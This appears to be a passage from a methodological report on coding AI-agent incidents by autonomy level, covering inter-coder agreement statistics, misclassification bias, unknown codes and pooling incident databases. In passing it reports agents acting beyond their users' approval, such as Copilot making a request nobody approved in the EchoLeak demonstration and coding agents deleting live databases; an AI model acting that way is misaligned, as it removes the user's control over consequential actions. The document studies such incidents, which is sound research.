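CSET's field records how autonomously the system operated at the time of the incident. Copilot made the request without anyone's approval, and the user had no apparent opportunity to notice or stop it, so the code is Level 1, graded as inferred. A coder who went by Copilot's usual job of offering information to a person would wrongly enter Level 3. Kumar and colleagues chose "assistant", a label that depends on who was in charge of the task. Both codes are correct under their own rules, but a researcher who read both fields as measures of human approval would draw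 opposite conclusions from them.

Feng and colleagues mention Microsoft Copilot as an example of Level 1, where an agent supports a user who stays in charge. That describes the product's ordinary use, but in this demonstration Copilot acted without the user's approval, which a Level 1 agent shouldn't do. Wang and colleagues would probably have left EchoLeak out of their dataset because they excluded cases without actual harm. If they had coded it, "low" would be consistent with their treatment of an Amazon Alexa speaker that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Nobody had approved that act either, but the couple were using the device in an ordinary exchange and hadn't delegated a longer task.

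### Signs of bad coding

A dataset built from public reports should contain unknowns. In three of the five incidents above, the accounts don't establish whether anyone was watching, and these are unusually well-publicised cases. If a file of several hundred incidents has an answer in every cell, the coders have probably filled the gaps with what seemed likely. CSET's AI Incident Database field definitions allow annotators to answer "maybe" when reports are unclear on several other points, such as whether a system had been deployed.

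Coders who take autonomy levels from marketing tend to give every incident involving a product the same level. If every Cursor incident has the same level, regardless of the user's settings or what the agent did, the coder has probably classified the product instead of the incident. The same is true if the supporting quotation comes from a product page or describes what the agent "can" do. An auditor can sort the records by product and reread those for any product whose level never varies. Some products have only one mode, so uniform codes don't prove an error.

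Headlines cause a similar problem. Words such as "rogue" and "confessed" make an agent seem more independent, and "user error" makes it seem less so, but none of them establishes who approved what. A simple check is to hide the headlines and have the coder find a sentence about the harmful act that supports the level. If there isn't one, the code should go back to "unknown". Kumar and colleagues took similar care in coding whether EchoLeak had caused harm. The title of the paper they cite calls it a "real-world" exploit, but they recorded a demonstration because they found no documented harm to a customer.

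## Checking whether coders agree

One auditor can check a file for codes that came from headlines or product pages, but measuring how much a code depends on who assigned it takes at least two people coding the same incidents independently. Researchers usually report agreement as a single number, most often Cohen's kappa. The same codes can produce a mediocre or an excellent score, depending on which statistic the researchers use and how many autonomy levels they keep.

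### Four statistics

Percent agreement is the percentage of incidents that both coders gave the same level. It's easy to understand, but it makes coders look more reliable than they are when one level is very common. If two people chose levels at random without reading the incidents, each writing "high" for 95% of them and "low" for the rest, they would still agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

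kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of incidents that one coder put at a level multiplied by the other coder's share for that level, summed across all levels. A kappa of 0.5 means the coders achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which suits unordered categories but loses information when the levels are ordered.

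Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to larger disagreements:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

Codes one, two or three levels apart get a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 with linear weights, and 1, 4 or 9 with quadratic weights. The observed penalty is the average over all incidents. Both weightings assume that the levels are in order and evenly spaced, which is doubtful for autonomy. The step from "a person approved the action" to "a person was only watching" may matter far more than the next step up.

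Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, and they don't all have to code every incident. It estimates chance agreement from everyone's codes pooled together, whereas kappa uses each coder's own distribution of codes. The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between two codes. The nominal rule counts all disagreements equally, while the ordinal rule uses the order of the levels and gives a disagreement more weight when many codes lie between the two levels. Alpha is the natural choice for several coders using an ordered scale.

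### One table, several answers

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into four autonomy levels. At level 1 the system only made a suggestion, at level 2 it acted after a person approved, at level 3 it acted while a person watched, and at level 4 it acted with nobody watching.

| | Coder B: 1 | Coder B: 2 | Coder B: 3 | Coder B: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: 1 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
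| Coder A: 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Coder A: 3 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 7 | 35 |
| Coder A: 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

The coders agree on the 62 incidents along the diagonal. Chance agreement is 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.275, so kappa is (0.62 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275), or 0.48.

All 38 disagreements are only one level apart, so weighted kappa is higher than unweighted kappa. The observed penalty is 0.38 points per incident with either linear or quadratic weights. Under random coding with the same totals, the penalty would average 1.175 points with linear weights and 2.255 with quadratic weights, which gives a linear-weighted kappa of 0.68 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.83. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.48 with the nominal rule and 0.83 with the ordinal rule.

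Merging levels changes the result again:

| Grouping | Question it answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels | Which level? | 62% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | Did the system act without a person's approval? | 84% | 0.68 |
| 1 against 2, 3 and 4 | Did the system act at all? | 92% | 0.81 |
| 1, 2 and 3 against 4 | Did it act with nobody watching? | 86% | 0.45 |

The last grouping has higher percent agreement than the split in the middle but a much lower kappa. Only 15 incidents are at level 4, so the coders would agree about 75% of the time by chance.

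Many researchers describe kappa values with labels that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977: "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. This one table could receive all three labels. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

A kappa is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Readers also need the number of levels, the weights and the share of incidents at each level, and preferably the full table of both coders' ratings. With the table, they can calculate agreement for a single level by doubling the number of incidents both coders put there and dividing by the sum of the two coders' totals for that level. This gives 87% for level 1, 40% for level 2, 57% for level 3 and 53% for level 4. The coders mostly agreed on which systems only made suggestions, but agreed much less on which actions a person had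 approved. Someone studying approval steps needs the 40% figure, which none of the kappas shows.

Kappa also has a margin of error. With 100 incidents, the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.61.

### Scales with unknowns

"Unknown" has no position on an ordered scale, so weighted kappa has no sensible penalty when one coder writes "unknown" and the other writes "level 3". Plain kappa can treat "unknown" as a fifth category, but it ignores the order of the other four.

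Treating unknowns as missing data when calculating alpha can hide disagreement about which incidents are unknown. Suppose the two coders had started with 140 incidents. Both coded 20 as "unknown", only one did so for another 20, and the remaining 100 are the ones in the table. With two coders, alpha drops every incident that has fewer than two levels, so the ordinal version would still be 0.83. But the coders disagreed on half of the 40 incidents that at least one of them marked unknown, and kappa for whether the reports establish the level would be only 0.58.

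It is better to report kappa for "known" against "unknown" separately from weighted kappa or ordinal alpha for the incidents to which both coders gave a level. A database can avoid the problem of ranking "unknown" among the levels by recording consent and supervision as separate questions, each with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". Plain kappa suits both questions because their answers don't need to be ranked. Separate questions also let two coders agree that nobody approved a deletion while disagreeing about whether anyone was watching.

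### What the published studies show

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 for their two autonomy bands, based on 139 of their 695 incidents. If those 139 were split like the whole corpus, about 65% low and 35% high, a kappa of 0.95 would mean roughly three disagreements. Autonomy was their most reliable field, and kappas for the twelve failure types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

This is good evidence that two well-prepared people can tell a chatbot conversation from a delegated task. It is much weaker evidence of how well a newcomer would do with the same codebook. The coders were the two lead authors, who had revised the failure types through more than sixteen rounds and probably shared many understandings they never wrote down. They had also worked through 200 randomly chosen incidents while writing the definitions. If they drew the 139 from the full corpus without excluding those 200,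 they would already have seen about 40 of the 139.

The mix of incidents also affects kappa. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots and voice assistants, so a dataset containing only coding agents would probably be mostly high-autonomy. If 95% of the 139 incidents had been high-autonomy, the same three disagreements would have produced a kappa of about 0.77. The two bands also merge the distinctions that are hardest to see in public reports. Wang and colleagues split the other 556 incidents between them, so only one person coded each of those.

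The nearest example of a test with an outside coder covers failure class, not autonomy level. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted AI failures into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety failures. An engineer at Meta then coded 20 of the incidents using only the class definitions and a description of each incident, without worked examples and without seeing or discussing Bajaj's labels. The engineer and Bajaj agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00.

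That is a fairer test of written definitions than having their authors apply them, but 20 incidents are very few. Even with a perfect score on 20, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 83%, which would mean a kappa of about 0.79. The engineer also worked from descriptions, so the test did not cover finding evidence in conflicting reports. Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote a related paper that the study cites, so the engineer was not entirely new to the subject.

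The engineer also rated their own confidence, choosing "high" for 17 incidents and "medium" for three that were borderline between two classes. Autonomy coders could usefully do the same, because two people can give the same answer even when both nearly chose another.

Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for their registry. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records while able to see those labels. They rightly say that this was not independent coding. A reviewer who sees "semi-autonomous" only has to decide whether it is acceptable, and may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. The review probably caught clear mistakes, but it can't show how often a second coder would have picked a neighbouring level. The registry has a flag for records whose causal role is debatable, but none for records whose autonomy level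 is debatable.

The registry's totals can be used to estimate how demanding a test of agreement would be. Its main analysis contains 83 assistants, 25 approval-gated copilots, 169 semi-autonomous systems and 59 fully autonomous ones. Two coders who used the labels at those rates would agree about 35% of the time by chance. Even if they agreed on 70% of records, kappa would be only about 0.54.

CSET's design allows agreement to be measured, because two annotators classified every incident independently. The AI Incident Database's description of the taxonomy gives no kappa for autonomy or any other field, but it appears under the name "CSETv1_Annotator-1", which suggests that the database stores at least some annotators' codes separately. If the site's download of the complete database includes both annotators' codes, anyone could calculate an autonomy kappa from them. They would first need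 to check that the codes date from before the peer review, since later corrections would make the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

Paeth and colleagues, who include one of the CSET taxonomy's designers, write that the taxonomy was partly intended to reduce variation between annotators. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions about each incident's setting to focus annotators on essential details. These changes reduced the variation but did not remove it, though Paeth and colleagues don't give a figure. They attribute the remaining variation partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

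Coders' personal backgrounds probably affect their autonomy ratings less than their judgments about whether somebody suffered an intangible harm. Missing facts may be the bigger problem. As Paeth and colleagues point out, operators may never have kept the relevant logs, or somebody may have destroyed them. If a codebook requires coders to choose a level anyway, they have to guess, and any agreement that more training produces won't be based on evidence. If the codebook allows "unknown", two careful coders can agree on that answer.

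### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of incidents for less than it costs to pay two people to code a few hundred, but the results of one test were discouraging. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) had three people tag five AI security incidents and compared their tags using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two coders share by the number used by either. The average was 0.71. The largest disagreements were about types of harm, where two of the coders had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was only about 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues advised using language models only to support human coders.

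The 0.55 comes from one product, so it doesn't show how well other models would do. The study also didn't test autonomy coding, and its taxonomy didn't cover AI agents. Five incidents are too few to establish a human benchmark, and the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance. But Bieringer and colleagues were right to compare the model's agreement with people to the agreement between people. A kappa of 0.60 between a model and a human coder is poor if two people reach 0.90, but about as good as can be expected if they reach 0.62.

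Other researchers have used models to code much larger sets of incidents, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with 9,001. The supporting quotations they required make a code easier to check, but don't guarantee that the code follows from them.

In the check most relevant to autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A second model could easily make the same mistake, since different models learn from much of the same text. High agreement between two models, or between two runs of one model, is therefore weak evidence that their codes are right. Checking accuracy still requires comparing a sample with independent human codes.

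The comparison also needs incidents that weren't used to develop the coding method. Bajaj wrote a simple keyword program that matched the author's labels on 49 of 50 incidents, but had developed its rules on those same 50. Bajaj therefore presents the result as a check on consistency and doesn't claim that the program would work on new incidents. A researcher who keeps rewording a model's instructions until its codes match the human ones has the same problem, and should set some incidents aside for testing once the wording is final.

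When the coder is a model, researchers can also run a test that is hard to run on people. They can replace the product's name in the reports with an invented one, remove the headlines, and have the model code the incident again. If the autonomy level changes, the model was probably relying on a dramatic headline or on what it knew about the product, neither of which is evidence about the harmful action.

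For now, it is sensible to use a model to find every passage that mentions approval, settings or supervision, and to flag human codes that no passage supports. The human coders should record their own answers before they see the model's. Otherwise, like the registry's second reviewer, they will have seen another answer before giving their own.

### Designing a proper test

A useful test for coding-agent incidents would use at least two coders, preferably three, who did not help write the codebook. They should get the codebook and a few practice incidents that don't appear in the test. If they need to ask what a rule means, the answer should go into the codebook before the test begins.

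All coders should work from the same dated set of original reports, because summaries may already include a judgement about autonomy. The researchers can also run a smaller exercise in which coders search for reports themselves. Comparing agreement in the two exercises would show how much disagreement comes from finding different evidence and how much from interpreting the same evidence differently.

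Coders may also disagree about which action to code, as they could in the Lovable incident. The researchers should first ask each coder to name the harmful action and record how often the answers match. They can then give every coder the same action and ask for its autonomy code. Otherwise, a low kappa could come from disagreement about either the action or its autonomy level.

The sample should contain similar numbers of incidents at each level, plus a group whose reports don't indicate the level. A random sample would have too few approved actions, since only about seven in 100 records in the registry's main analysis are labelled approval-gated. Somebody outside the test can assign provisional levels to select the incidents, but the coders shouldn't know how many to expect at each level, or they may adjust their answers to fit. Kappa from a balanced sample won't apply directly to a file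 with the usual mix of levels, so the researchers should publish results for each group, which others can reweight.

As a rough guide to sample size, suppose four codes are equally common and the coders agree on 80% of incidents. Kappa would be about 0.73, with a margin of error of about ±0.23 for 20 incidents, ±0.10 for 100 and ±0.07 for 200. The 200-incident sample would need 50 well-documented approved actions, which could be difficult to find because the registry's main analysis has only half that many approval-gated records.

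The coders should finish before they discuss anything, and the researchers should calculate agreement from those first answers. It's then worth sorting the disagreements by cause. If one coder missed a sentence, more careful reading would help. If both read the same sentence but applied a rule differently, as could happen with CSET's two wordings of Level 2, the codebook needs fixing. If the reports lack the fact, both coders should have written "unknown". In a project that lasts months, repeating the check on new incidents would show whether the coders have started to apply the rules differently from each other.

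Agreement does not show that the codes are correct, so the test should include incidents with session logs wherever possible. A separate team would code from the logs, while the main coders would see only the public reports. For example, codes based on the July accounts of the Hugging Face attack could be compared with METR's August investigation. Incidents with logs are rare, and companies that publish logs may not be typical. Companies could widen the sample by coding their own logs with the same codebook and releasing only the codes, but outsiders would have to trust the companies' coding.

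Researchers could also stage incidents. Volunteers would work with a coding agent on a disposable system, under approval settings that the researchers control and record, and then describe what went wrong as they would in a public post. Coders would see only the posts. These accounts would lack the anger and legal caution of real ones, but the researchers would know the correct autonomy level for each incident.

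When comparing codes with logs, the researchers should count "unknown" separately from a wrong level. A coder who writes "unknown" because the public reports never mention approval has followed the codebook correctly, even if the log shows a developer clicking "yes".

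## Comparing incidents across autonomy levels without being misled by the codes

A chart of incidents by autonomy level can mislead even when every code is right, because it also reflects how incidents become public. Wrong codes can also hide a real difference or create a false one. Kumar and colleagues' registry is useful for studying these problems because they publish the counts behind their percentages. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they coded them. Such a company gains if people conclude that autonomous agents are dangerous, but Kumar and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their figures.

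### Harm shares in the registry

The registry's main analysis covers 336 records of generative systems that acted. The table gives the number of records with realized harm at each autonomy level, broken down by how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated copilot | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
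| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The other rows suggest that the apparent rise in harm with agent independence in the bottom row reflects how the events became public, which almost determines whether a record shows harm. Of the 94 records of attacks and of failures without an attacker, 78 (83%) involve realized harm, compared with only 3 (1%) of the 242 records of disclosures and demonstrations. A demonstration normally has no victim, and an agent failure that hurts nobody seldom makes the news.

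Attacks and failures make up 8% of both the assistant and the approval-gated records, 31% of the semi-autonomous ones and 56% of the fully autonomous ones. These figures are close to the harm shares at each level. One likely reason for the differences between levels is that a security researcher can test a commercial assistant from an ordinary account and report a flaw before anyone exploits it, while the public tends to hear about an unattended bot after it has done damage.

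Kumar and colleagues therefore don't treat the rise from 8% to 54% as an effect of autonomy. They also note that the registry has no matched systems, such as the same product running with and without an approval step, and no information on how many agents run at each level.

The counts are also small. A conventional 95% interval around 2 of 25 runs from about 2% to 25%, so the approval-gated share could be as high as the semi-autonomous one even if the records were a random sample, which they aren't. Changing a few codes would also reverse the order of these two levels. If five of the 40 harmful semi-autonomous records turned out to involve an approved action, the approval-gated share would be 7 of 30 (23%) and the semi-autonomous share 35 of 164 (21%).

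That test deliberately moves only harmful records. If coders had made the same mistake equally often with harmless records, about 16 of those would move too, and the shares would be 15% and 24%, in the original order. The comparison is therefore most vulnerable to mistakes that are more common among harmful incidents. Most of the registry's sources don't report what happened to any safeguard, so nobody can rule out five such mistakes.

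### Adjusting for how incidents became public

An analyst can use direct standardization to recalculate the harm shares as if every autonomy level had the same mix of attacks, failures, disclosures and demonstrations. For each level, the analyst multiplies the harm share within each record type by that type's share of the whole collection, then adds up the results.

Kumar and colleagues did this for their full catalog of 487 records and got 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Because the full catalog also includes robots and vehicles, events in which an AI system was the target, and cases in which a person acted on its output, these percentages are not corrected versions of the 8%, 8%, 24% and 54%, which describe only the 336 records. Applying the same method to those 336 gives 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. The steady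 rise disappears in both calculations, and among the 336 records the gap between the highest and lowest percentages shrinks from 46 points to 10.

The adjusted percentages are also sensitive to individual records. The approval-gated figure of 28% depends on one attack and one failure, both harmful. If the attack had caused no harm, the figure would be 11%. About six points of the fully autonomous figure come from two harmful records among 26 disclosures and demonstrations.

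Even with thousands of records, standardization wouldn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because harm partly determines how an event becomes public. Suppose agents without approval steps fail more often, but newspapers report only failures that cause damage. Nearly every reported failure would then be harmful at every autonomy level, and the adjusted shares would look similar even though the risks differed. Kumar and colleagues use the adjustment to show that the original pattern depends on the mix of records, and it works well for that purpose.

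A single prolific publisher can also shift the overall harm share. One independent security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. These increases reflect which sources are counted rather than any change in the agents.

### What the percentages leave out

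In the registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involve realized harm, but this isn't the probability that such an agent will cause harm. If researchers published 60 more harmless demonstrations of fully autonomous agents, the share would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer.

Counts of harmful incidents have a different weakness. Suppose people run 900,000 sessions with approval prompts, 90 of which end in a harmful incident, and 100,000 sessions without prompts, 30 of which do. A chart of harmful incidents would show three times as many with prompts, although a session without prompts is three times as likely to end in one. To compare the rates, a reader needs the number of sessions at each level, which incident databases don't have.

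*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents on the autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and finds that most operate across several levels. ChatGPT Agent covers Levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at Levels 1 to 3 while a person designs an agent and Level 5 once the finished agent runs on automatic triggers. The index doesn't measure how often people use each product at each level, so its product counts can't substitute for session counts.

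Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own customers comes closer, but it covers only one company's models. Usage figures alone also wouldn't show whether human involvement prevents incidents, because involvement varies with task complexity. In the study, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks also go wrong more often, agents with less human involvement will have more incidents even if the involvement prevents nothing.

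Incident rates also depend on the unit of measurement. Anthropic's sample from its programming interface counts individual actions, only 0.8% of which appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic can't reliably group these actions into sessions, so a job with hundreds of file edits counts hundreds of times. An agent that makes many small edits would therefore have a very low incident rate per action, even if each of its sessions carried a substantial risk. Researchers could reasonably use actions, sessions or hours of work, as long as they use the same unit at every autonomy level.

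### Random coding errors hide differences

Suppose a dataset contains 200 high-autonomy incidents, 40% of them severe, and 200 low-autonomy incidents, 20% of them severe. Coders assign the wrong level to 20% of each group, at the same rate for severe incidents as for others.

| | Coded high | Coded low |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high autonomy | 160 incidents, 64 severe | 40 incidents, 16 severe |
| Truly low autonomy | 40 incidents, 8 severe | 160 incidents, 32 severe |
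| Total | 200 incidents, 72 severe (36%) | 200 incidents, 48 severe (24%) |

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12 because each coded group contains some incidents that belong in the other. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls this non-differential misclassification. In epidemiology, the "level" is usually a person's exposure to a substance, and the outcome is a disease. Such errors normally make an effect look smaller than it is, with some exceptions.

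With two levels, the size of the reduction follows a simple formula:

observed gap = true gap × (share of "high" codes that are right + share of "low" codes that are right − 1)

In the example, 80% of the codes are right in each group, so the true gap of 20 points is multiplied by 0.6 and appears as 12. Collecting more incidents with the same error rate would make the 12-point estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 20.

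The measured gap shrinks more when one level is rare. If only 50 incidents are truly high-autonomy and 350 are low-autonomy, the same 20% error rate results in 110 incidents coded "high", of which 70 are wrong. The share of severe incidents becomes 27% among those coded "high" and 21% among those coded "low", so less than seven points of the 20-point gap remain. The level people most want to study may be the rare one, as approval-gated agents are rare in the registry.

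If researchers know how often the codes are wrong, they can correct the observed gap of 12 by dividing it by 0.6. To measure how often the codes are wrong, they would need incidents that resemble the rest of the file and whose true levels they have established from session logs. Inter-coder agreement can't replace this check.

### Errors that depend on severity create differences

Coding errors are more dangerous when they are more common among severe incidents. In another hypothetical set of 200 high-autonomy and 200 low-autonomy incidents, 30% of each group is severe. Coders classify every high-autonomy incident correctly, but they misclassify low-autonomy incidents as high 25% of the time when the incident is severe and 5% of the time when it isn't.

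They therefore move 15 of the 60 severe low-autonomy incidents, and 7 of the 140 non-severe ones, into the high group. The high group now has 222 incidents, 75 of them severe (34%), and the low group has 178, 45 of them severe (25%). The miscoding alone created this nine-point gap. EFSA calls errors of this kind differential misclassification.

News coverage could easily cause such errors. A reporter is more likely to write that an agent "went rogue" when it has erased a company's records than when it has renamed a folder, and a coder who trusts that phrase will give the worse incident a higher level. Severity could also reduce errors, because severe incidents attract more reporting and sometimes an investigation, so coders may know more about who approved what.

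Even a small imbalance in errors can undo the usual expectation that they shrink a difference. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which errors only approximately unrelated to the outcome can exaggerate an effect. An analyst who writes that coding errors "would only weaken the result" has to show that coders made them equally often at each severity.

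One precaution is to have different people code autonomy and severity. A colleague would remove descriptions of the damage before the autonomy coder read the passages about settings, prompts and supervision. Some clues would remain, because deleting a live database sounds serious even without a description of the damage. The precaution also doesn't help when reports of severe incidents contain more about approval than other reports do. But it prevents a known outcome from directly influencing a doubtful autonomy code, and it takes little extra work.

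### Three or more levels

Random errors can exaggerate differences when a scale has more than two levels. *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) shows this with examples from epidemiology. The estimated effect for an intermediate category can be too large or even in the wrong direction, although the errors are unrelated to the outcome.

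Suppose there are 200 coding agent incidents in each of three autonomy categories, and coders mislabel a quarter of the unsupervised actions as supervised because the articles mention a developer at a desk. They make this mistake equally often for severe and other incidents.

| How the agent acted | True severe share | Severe share after the errors |
|---|---|---|
| After a person approved | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
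| While a person watched | 24 of 200 (12%) | 44 of 250 (18%) |
| With nobody watching | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

The gap between approved and watched actions has grown from two points to almost eight. Most of that difference comes from unsupervised actions in the wrong category, but someone reading the miscoded data might conclude that approval prompts are much better than supervision.

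Dosemeci and colleagues also gave two examples in which random errors reversed an overall trend. *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994) showed that random errors can't reverse the trend if the true risk consistently rises or falls with the true level and incidents at higher true levels get higher codes on average. A positive overall correlation between the true and recorded levels isn't enough to guarantee this.

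This is some reassurance when comparing the ends of an autonomy scale, but not when comparing them with the middle levels, as the example shows. It also depends on the errors being random and on risk changing in only one direction along the scale. The second condition might not hold, because agents that ask for approval constantly could be riskier than agents that ask only before deletions, since people stop reading the prompts.

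It is also too easy to confuse the lowest and highest levels. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review of occupational studies, notes that overestimates are especially likely when researchers confuse categories that aren't next to each other. A coder might make this mistake with an agent that its maker calls an "assistant" but that runs unattended overnight. Anyone who merges CSET's numbers with another scale without reversing them makes the same mistake for every incident at the lowest or highest level.

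### Incidents with an unknown level

Coders who record autonomy levels honestly will mark some incidents as unknown, and analysts have to decide how to treat them. Suppose a file has 200 incidents. A person approved the harmful action in 60, nobody did in 80, and the reports don't make clear whether anyone did in the other 60. Of those unclear incidents, 24 were severe. Any comparison of severity between the approved and unapproved incidents depends heavily on how analysts treat the 60 unclear ones.

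| Treatment of the 60 unknowns | Severe when approved | Severe when not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12 of 60 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Assume a person approved all of them | 36 of 120 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Assume nobody approved any of them | 12 of 60 (20%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Choose the levels that make approval look best | 12 of 96 (13%) | 56 of 104 (54%) |
| Choose the levels that make approval look worst | 36 of 84 (43%) | 32 of 116 (28%) |

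Leaving out incidents whose autonomy level is unknown is simple, and it gives the right answer if they resemble the known incidents at each level, but they probably don't. Users are reluctant to admit that they approved an action that led to a severe incident, so severe incidents with approval may be overrepresented among the unknowns. If they are, leaving out the unknowns makes approval steps look more protective than they are.

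Filling in missing codes with a product's default setting keeps all 200 incidents but treats assumptions as evidence. The first guess in the table halves the gap, and the opposite guess happens to leave it unchanged. Neither result shows that 60 of the codes are assumptions. Guesses based on defaults are also likely to be wrong in the same direction for every incident involving a given product, so the errors won't cancel out.

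The last two rows show the most extreme results that the missing facts allow. Severe harm could be anywhere from 15 points less common to 41 points more common without approval. So the file doesn't establish whether severe harm is more common among unapproved actions, even though the version without unknowns seems to show a clear 20-point gap.

Kumar and colleagues' bounds for disputed causal roles are a good example to follow. Their bounds on the harm share run from 27% to 42%. An analyst who just left out the disputed records would have found a share of 32% (100 of 315), almost the same as under the original labels, and concluded that the disputes hardly mattered.

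These bounds show what the answer could be for these particular records if the disputed facts were known. Unlike a usual margin of error, they would be about as wide in a larger collection with the same proportion of disputes. The registry doesn't flag disputes about autonomy codes, so nobody can calculate the same bounds for those codes.

Bounds can be too wide to be useful because they allow for implausible extremes, such as every severe unknown having been approved and every other one not. Analysts can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that approval was between one and two times as common among severe unknowns as among the others. They should state this assumption and show the full range beside the narrower one. Finding logs for some of the 60 incidents would be a better way to narrow the range.

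### Trends over time

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That 55% rise includes incidents that didn't involve agents. It could reflect more failures, more use of AI, more interest from journalists or more work by editors. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so the same chart can look different a few months later.

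High-autonomy incidents can make up a larger share of the total without becoming more numerous. Suppose a database recorded 100 high-autonomy incidents in each of two years, while low-autonomy incidents fell from 300 to 100 because newspapers ran fewer stories about rude chatbots. The high-autonomy share would rise from 25% to 50%. Charts of autonomy over time should therefore show the number of incidents as well as the percentages.

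Comparing autonomy levels can also mean comparing time periods. Wang and colleagues studied incidents from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly from the later years. They acknowledge that their comparison is partly between older and newer systems, which also differ in product maturity, where people used them and what journalists chose to report. Comparing levels within the same year would help, but few databases have enough coding-agent incidents in one year to make that possible.

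Coding practices can also change partway through a series. A team that fills in missing settings from product defaults would have recorded a sudden rise in autonomy when Claude Code's default changed in August 2026, even if users had not changed how they worked. To check for such shifts, coders can recode a sample of old incidents, mixed with new ones and with the original codes hidden. If the old incidents now get higher levels, part of the trend comes from changes in coding.

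The last point on a chart is often incomplete. Kumar and colleagues' data for 2026 stop on 5 September, and reports of earlier events will continue to appear after that date. The deletion of a database may become public within hours, but a vulnerability may stay confidential until the vendor has fixed it. Harmful incidents can therefore make up too large a share of the most recent months because the harmless disclosures haven't been published yet.

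### Combining databases

One reason to pool incident databases is that each misses many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in their titles in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. One had 16 and the other had 20, but only six appeared in both, so using both repositories improved their coverage.

Pooling the codes is also risky. Suppose one database contains mostly demonstrations, another contains mostly news stories, and neither shows any difference in harm between autonomy levels.

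| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Database of demonstrations | 15 of 150 harmful (10%) | 5 of 50 harmful (10%) |
| Database of news stories | 30 of 50 harmful (60%) | 90 of 150 harmful (60%) |
| Both together | 45 of 200 harmful (23%) | 95 of 200 harmful (48%) |

The combined data show a 25-point difference that exists in neither database. The difference arises because the news database contains more harmful incidents and also more high-autonomy ones. The imbalance in autonomy may come from the codebooks alone, if one team codes an agent that waits for approval as low autonomy and the other codes it as high. An analyst should show the results for each database before combining them. Recoding the original reports under a single codebook is safer, since the published levels don't convert cleanly from one scale to another.

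Databases also count different things. AI News reports that the OECD's monitor, which uses a broader automated process, reached 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. If the two were added together, the total would mostly reflect how the OECD selects news. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a campaign that affects thousands of people can be a single record, as can a flaw that affects nobody. They merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates to get their 487 records, and anyone combining the registry with other databases would have to search for duplicates again.

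Search terms can change the balance of autonomy levels before coding starts. Wang and colleagues found candidates through agent product names, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 incidents that these searches didn't match, and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that proportion holds for the rest, they missed about 230 incidents, which is a lot compared with the 695 they kept. Those 23 needed no new failure categories, but Wang and colleagues don't give their autonomy levels. If headline writers use "agent" mainly for systems that act alone, searching for that word will favour high-autonomy incidents.

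### Cars and robots among software agents

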